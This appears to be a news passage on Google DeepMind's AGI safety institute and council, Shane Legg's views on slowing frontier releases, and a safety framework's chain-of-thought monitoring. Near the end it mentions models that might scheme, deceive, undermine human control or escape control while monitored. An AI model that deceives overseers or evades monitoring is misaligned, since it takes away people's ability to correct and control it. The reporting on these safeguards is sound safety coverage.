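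The institute and the AGI Safety Council are easy to confuse because both deal with AGI, and Legg leads one and helps lead the other. But the institute argues in public and has no announced role in reviewing models, while the council works inside the company and publishes nothing under its own name.

The institute's directors also use a stricter definition of AGI. Their launch essay requires all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain, while the April 2025 post required human-level ability on only most cognitive tasks. If the company applied the stricter definition to the council's work, some very capable and possibly dangerous systems would not count as AGI. There is no sign that it has done so, and the launch essay covers risks that arise before AGI, including cyber attacks and biological threats.

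Legg gave an interview to the Financial Times around the time of the launch. Constantin reports Legg's view that AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had just called for companies to slow their releases of frontier models without pausing them. According to 凤凰网科技, Legg called the idea "interesting directionally" and "worth considering", but said people still needed to discuss how it would work.

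Legg's position is quite a strong one for a senior figure at a company whose chief executive had told staff a month earlier that they had to "accelerate". But he was giving his own opinion, which does not show that the AGI Safety Council has advised Google to slow its releases, or that Google would have to follow such advice.

One of the institute's first essays relates directly to the framework. In it, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, who wrote the April 2025 post with Legg, argue that developers should preserve their ability to read a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it answers. The DeepMind Institute presents this as a way to watch for scheming and deception. 凤凰网科技 reports that Shah and Dragan see a worrying decline in transparency in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. They think competition may weaken companies' incentives to keep reasoning readable and that regulation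 could help.

Google DeepMind relies on the same technique. In version 3.0 it suggested using an automated monitor to read the chain of thought of a model that might undermine human control. The company also described a second, more dangerous level, at which a model could escape control even while people or other systems were monitoring its output. It had no safeguard for that level and said it was still researching one. In version 3.1 it removed the second level and retained monitoring as a possible safeguard.
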